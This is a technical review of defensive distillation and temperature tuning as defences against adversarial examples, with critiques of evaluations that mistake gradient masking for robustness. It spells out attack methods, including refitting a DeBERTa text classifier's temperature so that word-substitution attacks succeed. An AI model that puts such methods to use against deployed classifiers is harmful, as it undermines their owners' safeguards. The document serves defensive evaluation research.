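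Repeating the sweep in 64-bit arithmetic would be a better test of whether rounding causes the elbow. A wrong class's probability would then round to zero only when its logit was at least about 745 below the highest, instead of about 104. The extra precision wouldn't change how flat the softmax is, so if the elbow moved to a higher temperature, rounding would be the cause.

The second network can still learn from labels that a high temperature has made nearly uniform, so near-uniformity doesn't set an upper limit on the temperature. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, trained image classifiers on soft labels at nine temperatures from 1 to 40. At T = 10, the top class's average probability was less than 0.01 above the others. The second network still learned from these differences, and did worse when all the wrong classes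 got the same probability.

### Why a weak attack picks the wrong temperature

The elbow rule measures robustness with JSMA, which masking disrupts. For a fixed limit on the size of the change, the accuracy a defender measures under any attack is

A(T) = R(T) + M(T)

where R is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within the limit. M is the share that do have one, but where the attack misses it. The defender sees only A. If R hardly changes with temperature, the temperature with the highest A is simply the one at which the attack misses most. A finer search makes matters worse, because it finds that temperature more reliably.

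A defender who chose by PGD results on CIFAR-10, for example, would pick T = 100 from the temperatures that Xuan and colleagues tested. In Yang's results with Square Attack, M was at least 91 percentage points for that network. Xuan and colleagues say they have no algorithm for finding the best temperature, but that tuning takes little effort because any temperature from 30 to 70 helps. Their convolutional networks were most accurate on unaltered images at T = 10 or T = 30, depending on the dataset, so the main reason to go higher is the PGD results.

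### Refitting the temperature before the attack

An attacker can undo much of the masking by choosing a new temperature for the finished model. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They divided a trained classifier's logits by a very small number, which made the classifier extremely confident without changing any prediction, so any robustness it gained had to be an illusion.

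Their main tests used DeBERTa, a language model that they trained further to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Three of the attacks replace words, and the fourth, DeepWordBug, changes characters. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack:

| Classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
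| Overconfident, temperature refitted by the attacker | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |

The attacks failed because they start by ranking words by their influence on the class probabilities, which was hard to measure in the overconfident classifier. For both PWWS and TextFooler, the rankings correlated at less than 0.3 with those from the ordinary classifier.

The refitting is a standard calibration method, meant to make a model's confidence match its accuracy:

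1. Collect the model's logits for some labelled examples that it wasn't trained on.
2. Find the temperature Tₐ that minimises −Σ log p_c(x; Tₐ), where p_c is the probability of the correct class.
3. Divide the logits by Tₐ and run the attack on this rescaled copy.
4. Try the resulting adversarial examples on the original model.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the model was trained. If distillation had multiplied every logit by exactly 100, step 2 would return a temperature 100 times higher than it does for the ordinary network, and the two rescaled copies would be identical.

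Calibration worked poorly on a classifier that Raina and colleagues had made extremely unsure, with about 50% confidence in every answer. Accuracy under DeepWordBug fell only from 32.18% to 31.52%. The average confidence after fitting was still 50.00004%, so the optimiser had evidently failed to find the right temperature. Raina and colleagues suggest that it is harder to find when it lies between 0 and 1. They then searched directly for the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy under attack on held-out examples, and accuracy fell to 21.98%. This search is slower, and it takes many similar queries, which a company might notice. They recommend calibration as the minimum for any robustness test.

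Extreme confidence can also arise by accident. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length at every training step made an ordinary classifier so confident that its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose to 59.10%. Calibration brought that accuracy back down to 21.11%. A defender should therefore refit the temperature of every candidate model, including any trained at T = 1.

### Gains that survive refitting

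Some of the benefit of a high training temperature remained after calibration. Raina and colleagues trained the film-review classifier at T = 200, without distillation, and returned to T = 1 for use. Its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack was 67.20% before calibration and 35.18% after it, compared with 21.11% for a calibrated classifier trained at T = 1. Calibration therefore reduced the apparent gain from 46 points to about 14. The gains under the other three attacks were between 3 and 10 points, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point.

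The best temperature varied widely between tasks. For each task, this table gives the temperature with the highest accuracy under PWWS after calibration:

| Task | Best T of those tested | Accuracy under PWWS at T = 1 | At the best T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 200 | 21.36% | 31.49% |
| Emotions in tweets | 200 | 11.85% | 16.28% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 10 | 10.23% | 11.98% |
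| Whether a text answers a question | 50 | 19.79% | 22.54% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 10 | 28.63% | 32.75% |
| News topics, full training set | 1 | 43.00% | 43.00% |
| News topics, 10,000 training articles | 10 | 42.08% | 50.42% |

For the tweets, T = 200 also lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 92.72% to 85.67%, which few defenders would accept. For the news data, raising the temperature helped with a small training set and hurt with the full one. This makes it hard to set a fixed rule, and a defender who collects more data may have to choose the temperature again.

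These gains are less certain than the illusion itself. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and some of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Raina and colleagues also used only calibration here, not the direct search, so some masking may remain. They suggest that the classifier becomes harder to fool because its logits are further apart, but scaling all the logits by the same factor can't have that effect. If the gains are real, training must have moved the decision boundaries, and the experiments don't show why.

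Within each task, robustness peaked at similar temperatures for all four attacks. Raina and colleagues therefore advise developers to tune the temperature with one attack and expect the gain to carry over to others. This advice is reasonable for attacks of the same kind, but all four search by measuring how small edits change the output, so they could share a weakness that other kinds of attack lack.

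### Low-Temperature Distillation

Chen and Lee (2021) argue in *LTD* for a low temperature and apply it only to the teacher's labels. Their method, Low-Temperature Distillation, is a form of adversarial training. They observe that many images are ambiguous. An ImageNet photograph, for instance, may show several objects but have only one label. Soft labels can reflect this ambiguity, but a high temperature also gives probability to classes unrelated to the image.

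The method uses unequal temperatures to avoid gradient masking. An ordinary teacher produces soft labels at a temperature τ, while the student's own softmax stays at the same temperature during training and in use. The student therefore has no reason to stretch its logits, and there is no switch at the end to saturate its probabilities. It minimises

L( Z(x), pᵗ(τ) ) + λ · ΔL(x′, x)

where Z(x) is the student's output for image x, pᵗ(τ) is the teacher's soft label and x′ is an adversarial version of x. The first term fits the soft labels. The second penalises any difference between the student's outputs for x and x′, with a weight λ of about 6.

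Chen and Lee measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. These are their best results:

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 86.28% | 58.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 64.32% | 31.13% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 68.10% | 42.08% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of this robustness. On CIFAR-100, a network of the same design reached 28.86% without the soft labels, and on ImageNet the best earlier result for the same architecture was 38.14%. For CIFAR-10, Chen and Lee also varied the teacher's temperature in a simpler version of the method:

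| Labels | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Soft, τ = 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| Soft, τ = 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| Soft, τ = 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| Soft, τ = 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| Soft, τ = 15 | 94.72% | 0% |
| Soft, τ = 20 | 94.39% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the hard labels. Raising τ from 1 to 5 added only 0.7 points, and Chen and Lee don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The collapse at τ = 15 is the stronger finding. Networks trained at that temperature had almost 100% robust accuracy during training, so a defender who trusted that figure would have picked one of the worst temperatures in the table. Keeping the student's temperature fixed evidently doesn't prevent masking when the labels are too soft.

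They choose τ in two steps. They first train networks on unaltered images with labels at several temperatures, and discard the temperatures at which accuracy falls below a threshold. They then search the remaining range for the temperature that minimizes the training loss above.

Neither step guards against the collapse. Accuracy on unaltered images was highest at τ = 15, and the only temperature excluded was 50. The training loss is also a poor way to compare temperatures if its first term is the usual cross-entropy, because softer labels raise that term's minimum. For two classes, the minimum is 0.008 with a label of 0.999 and 0.001, but 0.50 with a label of 0.8 and 0.2. The search would then favour low temperatures whatever their effect on robustness. The AutoAttack results are a much better reason to choose τ = 5.

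### Whether theory predicts the best temperature

No published theory found for this topic predicts which temperature makes a classifier most robust. Chen and Lee come closest, with a theorem about labels for two classes. Let y₁ and y₂ be the true probabilities of the two classes for an ambiguous image, with y₁ the larger, and let p₁(t) and p₂(t) be the teacher's probabilities at temperature t. Raising the temperature from t₁ to t₂ brings the labels closer to the truth if

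y₁ / y₂ ≤ | log( p₂(t₂) / p₂(t₁) ) / log( p₁(t₂) / p₁(t₁) ) |

If the label changes from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.99 and 0.01, the right-hand side is about 254, so the change is an improvement if the less likely class has a true probability of at least 0.4%. If the label changes from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.75 and 0.25, the right-hand side is about 3.5, and the less likely class must have a true probability of at least 22%. Few images are that ambiguous, which is the argument for a low temperature.

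Calibration can estimate the temperature that brings the soft labels closest to the true probabilities on average, even though nobody knows those probabilities for any single image. It finds the temperature that best fits the correct labels of held-out images, which are in effect samples from the true probabilities. A defender could compute this temperature from the teacher without training a second network. However, accurate soft labels don't necessarily move the decision boundaries further from the images.

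Other work gives formulas for temperature that are meant to improve ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to attack. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) calculates the temperature from the number of features passed to a network's last layer, with corrections for the number of classes and the difficulty of the task. *Adaptive Temperature Based on Logits Correlation in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) sets it from the largest logit. *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) bases it on the spread of the logits. It also derives from information theory that the teacher and student can have different temperatures, and that these can vary from image to image.

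Even for accuracy, the best temperature depends on how the networks are trained. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that T = 1 worked best for students at every size tested, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters. Frank and Davis found that image classifiers could do best at T = 10 or more after long training, but that low temperatures did better with plain gradient descent and short training. T = 1 was also often best when the teacher had learned only from the target dataset, as it does in defensive distillation. Frank and Davis note that practitioners usually try several temperatures or copy one from earlier work.

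A theory of robustness would be even harder to develop. The scale of the logits doesn't affect where adversarial examples lie, so the theory would have to predict how the temperature changes the decision boundaries that training produces. That effect depends on the data, the architecture and the optimiser.

### A defensible procedure

Without such a theory, the defender has to train models at several temperatures and attack them well. A reasonable procedure is:

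1. Decide what changes an attacker may make, and set a limit at which some images survive attack and others don't. If every model scores near 0%, the test can't distinguish between temperatures.
2. Train several models at each candidate temperature, including T = 1, with different random seeds.
3. Refit the temperature of each finished model, then attack it through its logits. Also try examples made on an undistilled network, and run an attack that sees only predicted classes.
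4. Count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.
5. Compare temperatures by this combined figure. Treat them as tied if the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and break ties by accuracy on unaltered images.

The numbers below are invented to show how this might work for a small image classifier. Each is the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over five training runs. The combined figure also has the range across those runs in brackets.

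| T | PGD on cross-entropy | Logit attack | Transfer | Predicted classes only | All but PGD combined | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 31 | 58 | 35 | 30 (28–32) | 81.0 |
| 5 | 49 | 36 | 57 | 39 | 35 (33–37) | 81.6 |
| 20 | 78 | 37 | 55 | 40 | 36 (33–38) | 80.9 |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 49 | 33 | 31 (27–34) | 80.2 |

A defender who relied on either PGD or the logit attack would choose T = 100. But at that temperature, the attack that sees only predicted classes does more damage than the logit attack, even though it has less information. The logit attack must have malfunctioned, and the defender should fix it before trusting that row. The combined figure is lower than any single attack's because the attacks fool the model on different images.

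T = 20 has the highest combined figure, but it leads T = 5 by only one point and their ranges overlap almost completely. The higher accuracy of T = 5 on unaltered images is then a reason to choose it. Every run at T = 5 beat every run at T = 1, so robustness gives some reason to raise the temperature in this example.

The transfer column shows why a transfer attack isn't enough by itself. When Raina and colleagues tested an overconfident, adversarially trained classifier on PWWS examples made against an ordinary one, its accuracy stayed at 50.00%. When they calibrated the same classifier and attacked it directly, its accuracy fell to 23.08%.

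Repeated runs matter because differences between temperatures can be small. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) describes a method that trains a small network to match a robust teacher on adversarial examples. At five temperatures from 1 to 50, the small network's accuracy under PGD was between 48.77% and 50.42%, with no trend. The highest figure was at T = 30, but this might only reflect random variation between runs.

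This procedure requires a lot of training. Testing four temperatures with five runs each means training 40 networks, since every distilled model needs its own teacher. The defender should also keep some images aside and attack the chosen model on those, using attacks adapted to it. The defender should report that result instead of the model's score in the comparison, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

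## Later defences that keep distillation or temperature

In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel revised defensive distillation, replacing the high temperature with T = 1 in both networks throughout. They accepted that attackers could defeat the original version with a substitute model or an optimisation attack that avoided the masked gradients. Most later work on robust distillation relies on adversarial training instead, and uses the teacher to improve it. One defence from 2026 returns to high temperatures, and its test results closely resemble those of the original defensive distillation.

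### The 2017 revision

The revised method passes on how uncertain the teacher is about each image:

1. Train the teacher on hard labels in the usual way.
2. Run each training image through the teacher N times with dropout switched on. Dropout disables some units at random, so the logits differ from pass to pass.
3. Measure how much the logits vary, and call this the uncertainty σ(x).
4. Give the image a new label, which divides the probability between the correct class and an extra "outlier" class.
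5. Train the distilled model on the new labels.

The uncertainty is

σ(x) = (1/N) Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ(x) − z̄ⱼ(x))²

where zⱼᵐ is the logit for class j on pass m and z̄ⱼ is its average over all passes. If σ_max is the highest uncertainty of any training image, the new label is

- 1 − α · σ(x) / σ_max for the correct class,
- α · σ(x) / σ_max for the outlier class,
- 0 for every other class.

Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9, so the label for the most uncertain image gives 0.1 to its digit and 0.9 to "outlier". A scanned 7 with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for "7" and 0.45 for "outlier". The distilled model therefore learns to reject the most uncertain images. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that it would also reject inputs far from its training data, including adversarial examples. An attack fails if the model outputs either the original class or "outlier".

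Little of the original distillation is left. The teacher contributes only one number per image, so the labels no longer contain any information about which digits look alike.

They also added a term to the training loss to protect against very small changes:

−γ · max( maxⱼ zⱼ(x) − z_y(x), κ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, j runs over the other real classes, and κ is 40. The printed formula probably has a sign error. For a correctly classified image the difference between the logits is negative, so the outer maximum is always 40 and the term has no effect on training.

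The method was tested only on MNIST, with 20 dropout passes. The distilled model classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for the undefended network, and rejected fewer than 1% as outliers. A one-step gradient attack, JSMA and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack each fooled the undefended network more than 90% of the time. The defended model correctly classified or rejected a large share of the one-step and JSMA examples when the changes had an L2 size below 4, but it did worse as the changes grew. Above an L2 size of 5, the changes began to alter the digits themselves. The version of Carlini and Wagner's attack still evaded the defence when its confidence setting was between 2 and 2.5.

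The L2 limit of 4 is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled ordinary MNIST networks with an average L2 change of about 2, so a cruder attack that fails at 3 or 4 may have missed a much closer adversarial example.

Better evidence supports the claim that the revision avoids gradient masking. Papernot and McDaniel made adversarial examples on substitute networks, some with the defence and some without, and tested them on the defended model. These examples fooled it about as often as white-box examples made directly on that model. Against the original method, FGSM had failed when applied directly to the distilled model but succeeded when the examples were made on a substitute.

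None of these tests used an attack designed for the outlier class. The one-step attack raises the loss for the correct class, and the easiest way to do that may be to push the image towards "outlier", which counts as a success for the defence. An adapted version would leave the outlier class out of its loss. This flaw can't explain all the results, because the other two attacks did aim at real classes, and the undefended substitute model used to make some of the examples had no outlier class. Nobody appears to have published a later attack on this version of the defence. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

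### Training the student on attacked images

Adversarial robustness distillation gives a network, usually a small one, some of the robustness of an adversarially trained teacher. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* introduced the basic method, ARD:

1. Train a teacher adversarially.
2. For each training image x, run PGD against the student, the network that will learn from the teacher. This gives a change δ that raises the student's loss.
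3. Compute the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image.
4. Adjust the student so that its probabilities for the altered image come closer to them.

The student minimises

α T² · KL( s(x + δ), q(x) ) + (1 − α) · ℓ( s(x), y )

where s and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature T. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and ℓ is the usual loss for the correct label y. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. In most of the experiments α was 1, which removes the second term.

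Defensive distillation trains neither network on attacked images. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) trains the student to classify them correctly, so when projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an attacked image that crosses the decision boundary, training moves the boundary directly.

The CIFAR-10 results below help separate the effect of the teacher from that of the attacked images. Every student was a MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and every teacher was a ResNet-18. The last column gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255.

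| Teacher | Student's training images | Unaltered test images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Unaltered | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| None | Attacked | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Adversarially trained | Attacked | 79.47% | 50.22% |

Training the student on attacked images without a teacher gave 46.90% accuracy under attack, and adding a robust teacher raised this by about three points. An ordinary teacher made the student slightly less robust than no teacher, though more accurate on unaltered images. The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 44.46% under PGD, and a second ResNet-18 that learned from it through ARD scored 51.21%.

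A student trained on unaltered images can inherit its teacher's robustness, as the second row of the table shows, but not reliably. When the teacher was a larger network with a robust accuracy of 56.61%, the student reached 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, the teacher scored 28.36% and the student 1.30%. Melis and colleagues got a similar result on CIFAR-10 with a teacher and student of the same shape. Under a stronger set of attacks, the teacher scored 42.48%. A student trained on unaltered images scored 0.52%, and one trained on attacked images scored 41.64%.

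### What the temperature still does

In ARD, the temperature changes how much the student learns about unlikely classes, but it doesn't stretch the logits as defensive distillation does. Melis and colleagues prove that soft labels give the student a finite target. At T = 1, the best gap between its logits for classes i and j is

log( qᵢ / qⱼ )

With hard labels, no finite logit gap minimises the loss, which keeps falling as the correct logit moves further ahead. With a teacher's soft labels q at temperature T, the loss is lowest when the gap between the student's logits i and j is T · log(qᵢ / qⱼ), which is the gap between the teacher's own logits. A student that matches its teacher at T = 30 therefore ends up with logits of the teacher's size. If the teacher was trained at T = 1, those logits are of ordinary size, and the student's softmax doesn't saturate when its temperature returns to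 1.

This probably explains the 0.0% in the first row of the table. Distillation there used T = 30, and Xuan and colleagues had found that a network trained at that temperature kept 91.09% accuracy under PGD. But their network learned from hard labels at T = 30, which stretches the logits, while the ordinary teacher in the table seems to have learned at T = 1. The 0.0% is therefore good evidence that soft labels alone don't protect a network from PGD, but it doesn't test the full defensive procedure, in which the teacher also trains at a high temperature.

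The choice of temperature matters little in these methods. A student that learned on unaltered images from an adversarially trained teacher had an accuracy under PGD of 35.44% at T = 1 and between 38.21% and 38.65% at four temperatures from 10 to 100. Even at T = 100, accuracy did not jump suddenly as it does with gradient masking. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* uses T = 30 for CIFAR-10 and T = 5 for CIFAR-100. Melis and colleagues use T = 1 throughout.

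### Results under AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that researchers run with fixed settings, so that they can compare defences fairly. It consists of:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss,
- Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio,
- the boundary attack FAB,
- Square Attack.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. Very large logits should disable only the first, APGD on the cross-entropy loss, so AutoAttack is a much better test of a distilled network than FGSM or PGD alone.

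*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent results for small networks. After the student has learned from the teacher, which is where most methods stop, CARD uses the student to improve the teacher, then trains the student further with the improved teacher. For unaltered images, the teacher learns from the student's prediction on a copy changed slightly to make the student more accurate. The teacher also learns from altered images on which its prediction differs most from the student's prediction for the original. The temperature during this step is 1.

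These are accuracies under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. The student is a ResNet-18, and the teacher is a larger network.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 54.33% | 29.19% |
| Best student-sized network without a teacher | 50.01% | 26.04% |
| ARD | 50.01% | 26.42% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 52.65% | 28.17% |
| CARD | 53.10% | 29.00% |

Distillation closes most of the gap between the small network and the large one. Most of that progress came before CARD, which adds less than one point on either dataset. Some of CARD's gain comes from longer training. In a test with MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-100, further training with the unchanged teacher raised accuracy from 25.55% to 26.15%, and improving the teacher before this training raised it to 26.40%.

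CARD's results differ from the pattern that revealed defensive distillation's weakness. One CARD student classified 59.66% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly and 28.19% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was about 58% or higher on adversarial examples made on six ordinary networks, and between 40% and 46% on those made on three adversarially trained networks. Attacks with full access to the student reduced its accuracy the most, as expected when the gradients are usable.

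A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with 15 published robust networks as teachers. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies for four of them. Its last column gives the share of adversarial examples crafted against the student that had a similar effect on the teacher to those crafted against the teacher itself.

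| Teacher | Student | Examples that also affect the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |

A network trained with Low-Temperature Distillation produced the best student, although it was the least robust of these four teachers. The strongest teacher produced one of the weaker students.

Lee and Chung attribute the failures to overconfidence. The unhelpful teachers assign almost all the probability to the correct class even on the student's adversarial examples, so their soft labels are close to hard ones, and the students overfit. Test accuracy under PGD fell by 5.4 and 7.0 points between its peak and the end of training with the two unhelpful teachers in the table, compared with 0.2 points or less with the other two. Lee and Chung also mixed the correct hard label into the output of a helpful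 teacher. The more of it they added, the more the student's predictions under attack depended on which images it had trained on.

The SAAD method weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities for the attacked version, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. With two classes, an image given probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, so it would count about 12 times as much as an image given 0.99 and 0.01, which has an entropy of 0.06. A higher temperature would also soften an overconfident teacher's labels, but for every image.

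With the strongest teacher, SAAD raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy to 50.34%, from 44.94% for the best earlier distillation method. Adversarial training without a teacher reached 46.46%, so the earlier methods made the student less robust. On CIFAR-100, SAAD reached 27.58%, compared with 24.81%. These are averages of three runs, and the differences are many times larger than the variation between runs. With a helpful teacher, though, SAAD scored 52.69% and the earlier method 52.55%. A defender who can choose the teacher may gain more from that choice than from SAAD's weighting.

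### Distillation for certified robustness

Melis and colleagues use a robust teacher to train networks whose robustness a computer can prove. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL( q(x), s(x + δ) ) + α · L_IBP

The first term is ARD at T = 1. The second comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which works out the lowest and highest values each unit can take when the pixels change by up to ε. Suppose a unit subtracts twice its second input from its first, where the first ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. Its output then lies between −0.2 and 0.4. Repeating this for every layer gives a lower limit on the correct class's lead, and L_IBP is the training loss computed from that worst case.

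Interval bounds are loose, but training on them produces networks that are easier to verify. After training, a more exact program searches for a proof that no adversarial example exists within the limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the program finds a proof. The last column gives the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP, an earlier method that combines the same two kinds of training but uses hard labels instead of a teacher.

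| Dataset and limit | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Certified with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 27.73% |

On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, proofs show that the network's robust accuracy is at least 35.84%, and attacks show that it is at most 36.69%. No future attack within that limit can therefore lower the measured figure by more than 0.85 points. Nobody has such a guarantee for a defensively distilled network of useful size.

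Making the student provably robust lowered its ordinary accuracy, however. The teacher for that row classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, almost 20 points more than the student, and 41.99% under AutoAttack. The verifier couldn't prove anything about the teacher on the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Distillation added less than one point of certified accuracy in every setting, and most of the provable robustness comes from the interval bounds. SortNet, a network with a special architecture, did better at 8/255, with 40.39%.

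### E-SMAD and a temperature for each class

Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *E-SMAD*, return to high temperatures and train only on unaltered images. They replace the single distilled model with three students and average their answers:

1. Train a teacher on hard labels at T = 20.
2. Choose ten temperatures, one for each class, for example 20 to 29.
3. For each training image, give the correct class the lowest temperature. Assign the other nine to the wrong classes in an order that differs between students.
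4. Divide the teacher's and the student's logits by these temperatures, and train the student to match the resulting probabilities. Add an ordinary hard-label loss at T = 1.
5. In use, average the three students' logits and apply an ordinary softmax.

One student might divide the logit for "1" by 21 and the logit for "4" by 29, while another does the reverse. Naseem and colleagues expected the students to learn different decision boundaries, so that a change that fools one student would often fail to fool their average.

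They used four untargeted white-box attacks: FGSM, BIM (FGSM repeated in small steps), PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W). The first three could change each pixel by up to 0.1. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The table gives attack success rates for the teacher and for E-SMAD with three ranges of temperature:

| Dataset | Attack | Teacher | 2 to 11 | 10 to 19 | 20 to 29 |
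|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 7.7% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| MNIST | BIM | 22.3% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | PGD | 54.2% | 16.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| MNIST | C&W | 30.5% | 34.2% | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 88.0% | 73.6% | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM | 100% | 97.5% | 67.0% | 32.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 100% | 99.7% | 93.9% | 78.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | C&W | 99.5% | 98.2% | 97.0% | 94.3% |
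| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 90.8% | 87.8% | 63.3% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 99.5% | 99.6% | 69.9% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 99.5% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gradient masking explains the table better than Naseem and colleagues' conclusion that higher temperatures smooth the decision boundaries and make the ensemble more robust. As the temperature rises, the attacks that usually work through the softmax fail more often, while C&W, which works on the logits, does about as well as before. Naseem and colleagues don't report the size of the logits, but their procedure is likely to produce large ones, because the teacher learns from hard labels at T = 20 and the students copy it at raised temperatures.

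The gap between BIM and PGD is another sign that E-SMAD's robustness may not be real, because real robustness would be unlikely to stop one of these attacks so much more often than the other. The two attacks had the same perturbation limit, step size and number of steps, and normally differ only in that PGD starts from a random point near the image. On CIFAR-10, both fooled the teacher 99.5% of the time. Against E-SMAD at the highest temperatures, BIM succeeded 40.5% of the time and PGD 88.7%. If the gradient is zero at the original image, BIM can't move, but PGD's random start may land where the gradient is usable.

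Naseem and colleagues give neither a size limit for the C&W attack nor the size of the changes it made, so its 100% success on CIFAR-10 doesn't by itself prove that the network is fragile. On MNIST, the attack seems to have malfunctioned or had an unreported limit, because it fooled even the teacher only 30.5% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's own version succeeded on every MNIST image they tried, with or without distillation. Naseem and colleagues allowed 100 steps per search, which may have been too few.

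E-SMAD had the lowest attack success rate in 8 of 12 comparisons with three other ensemble defences. All eight were against FGSM, BIM or PGD, where gradient masking could explain the result. Under C&W, E-SMAD did worst on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and tied for worst on CIFAR-10.

 

The experiments also give little support to the idea behind the ensemble. With temperatures from 20 to 29 on CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the individual students 87.8% of the time on average and the ensemble 88.7%. For FGSM, the rates were 36.4% and 34.9%. The individual students therefore already had most of the apparent protection. Naseem and colleagues don't compare these students with ones trained at a single shared temperature, so the experiments don't show that separate temperatures for each class help. Averaging did improve ordinary accuracy, from 90.65% for the students to 91.83% for the ensemble.

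Naseem and colleagues did not adapt any of the four attacks to large logits or to the ensemble, and they report no results for AutoAttack, transferred examples or attacks that see only predicted classes. An attacker could easily adapt an attack by dividing the averaged logits by about 20, much as Carlini and Wagner did with distilled networks. The ensemble needs no special treatment, because the average of three fixed networks has gradients just as a single network does. The results show that E-SMAD often stops unmodified FGSM and BIM. To show that it also makes adversarial examples lie further from the original inputs, someone would need to run an adapted attack at several perturbation limits and report the distances.
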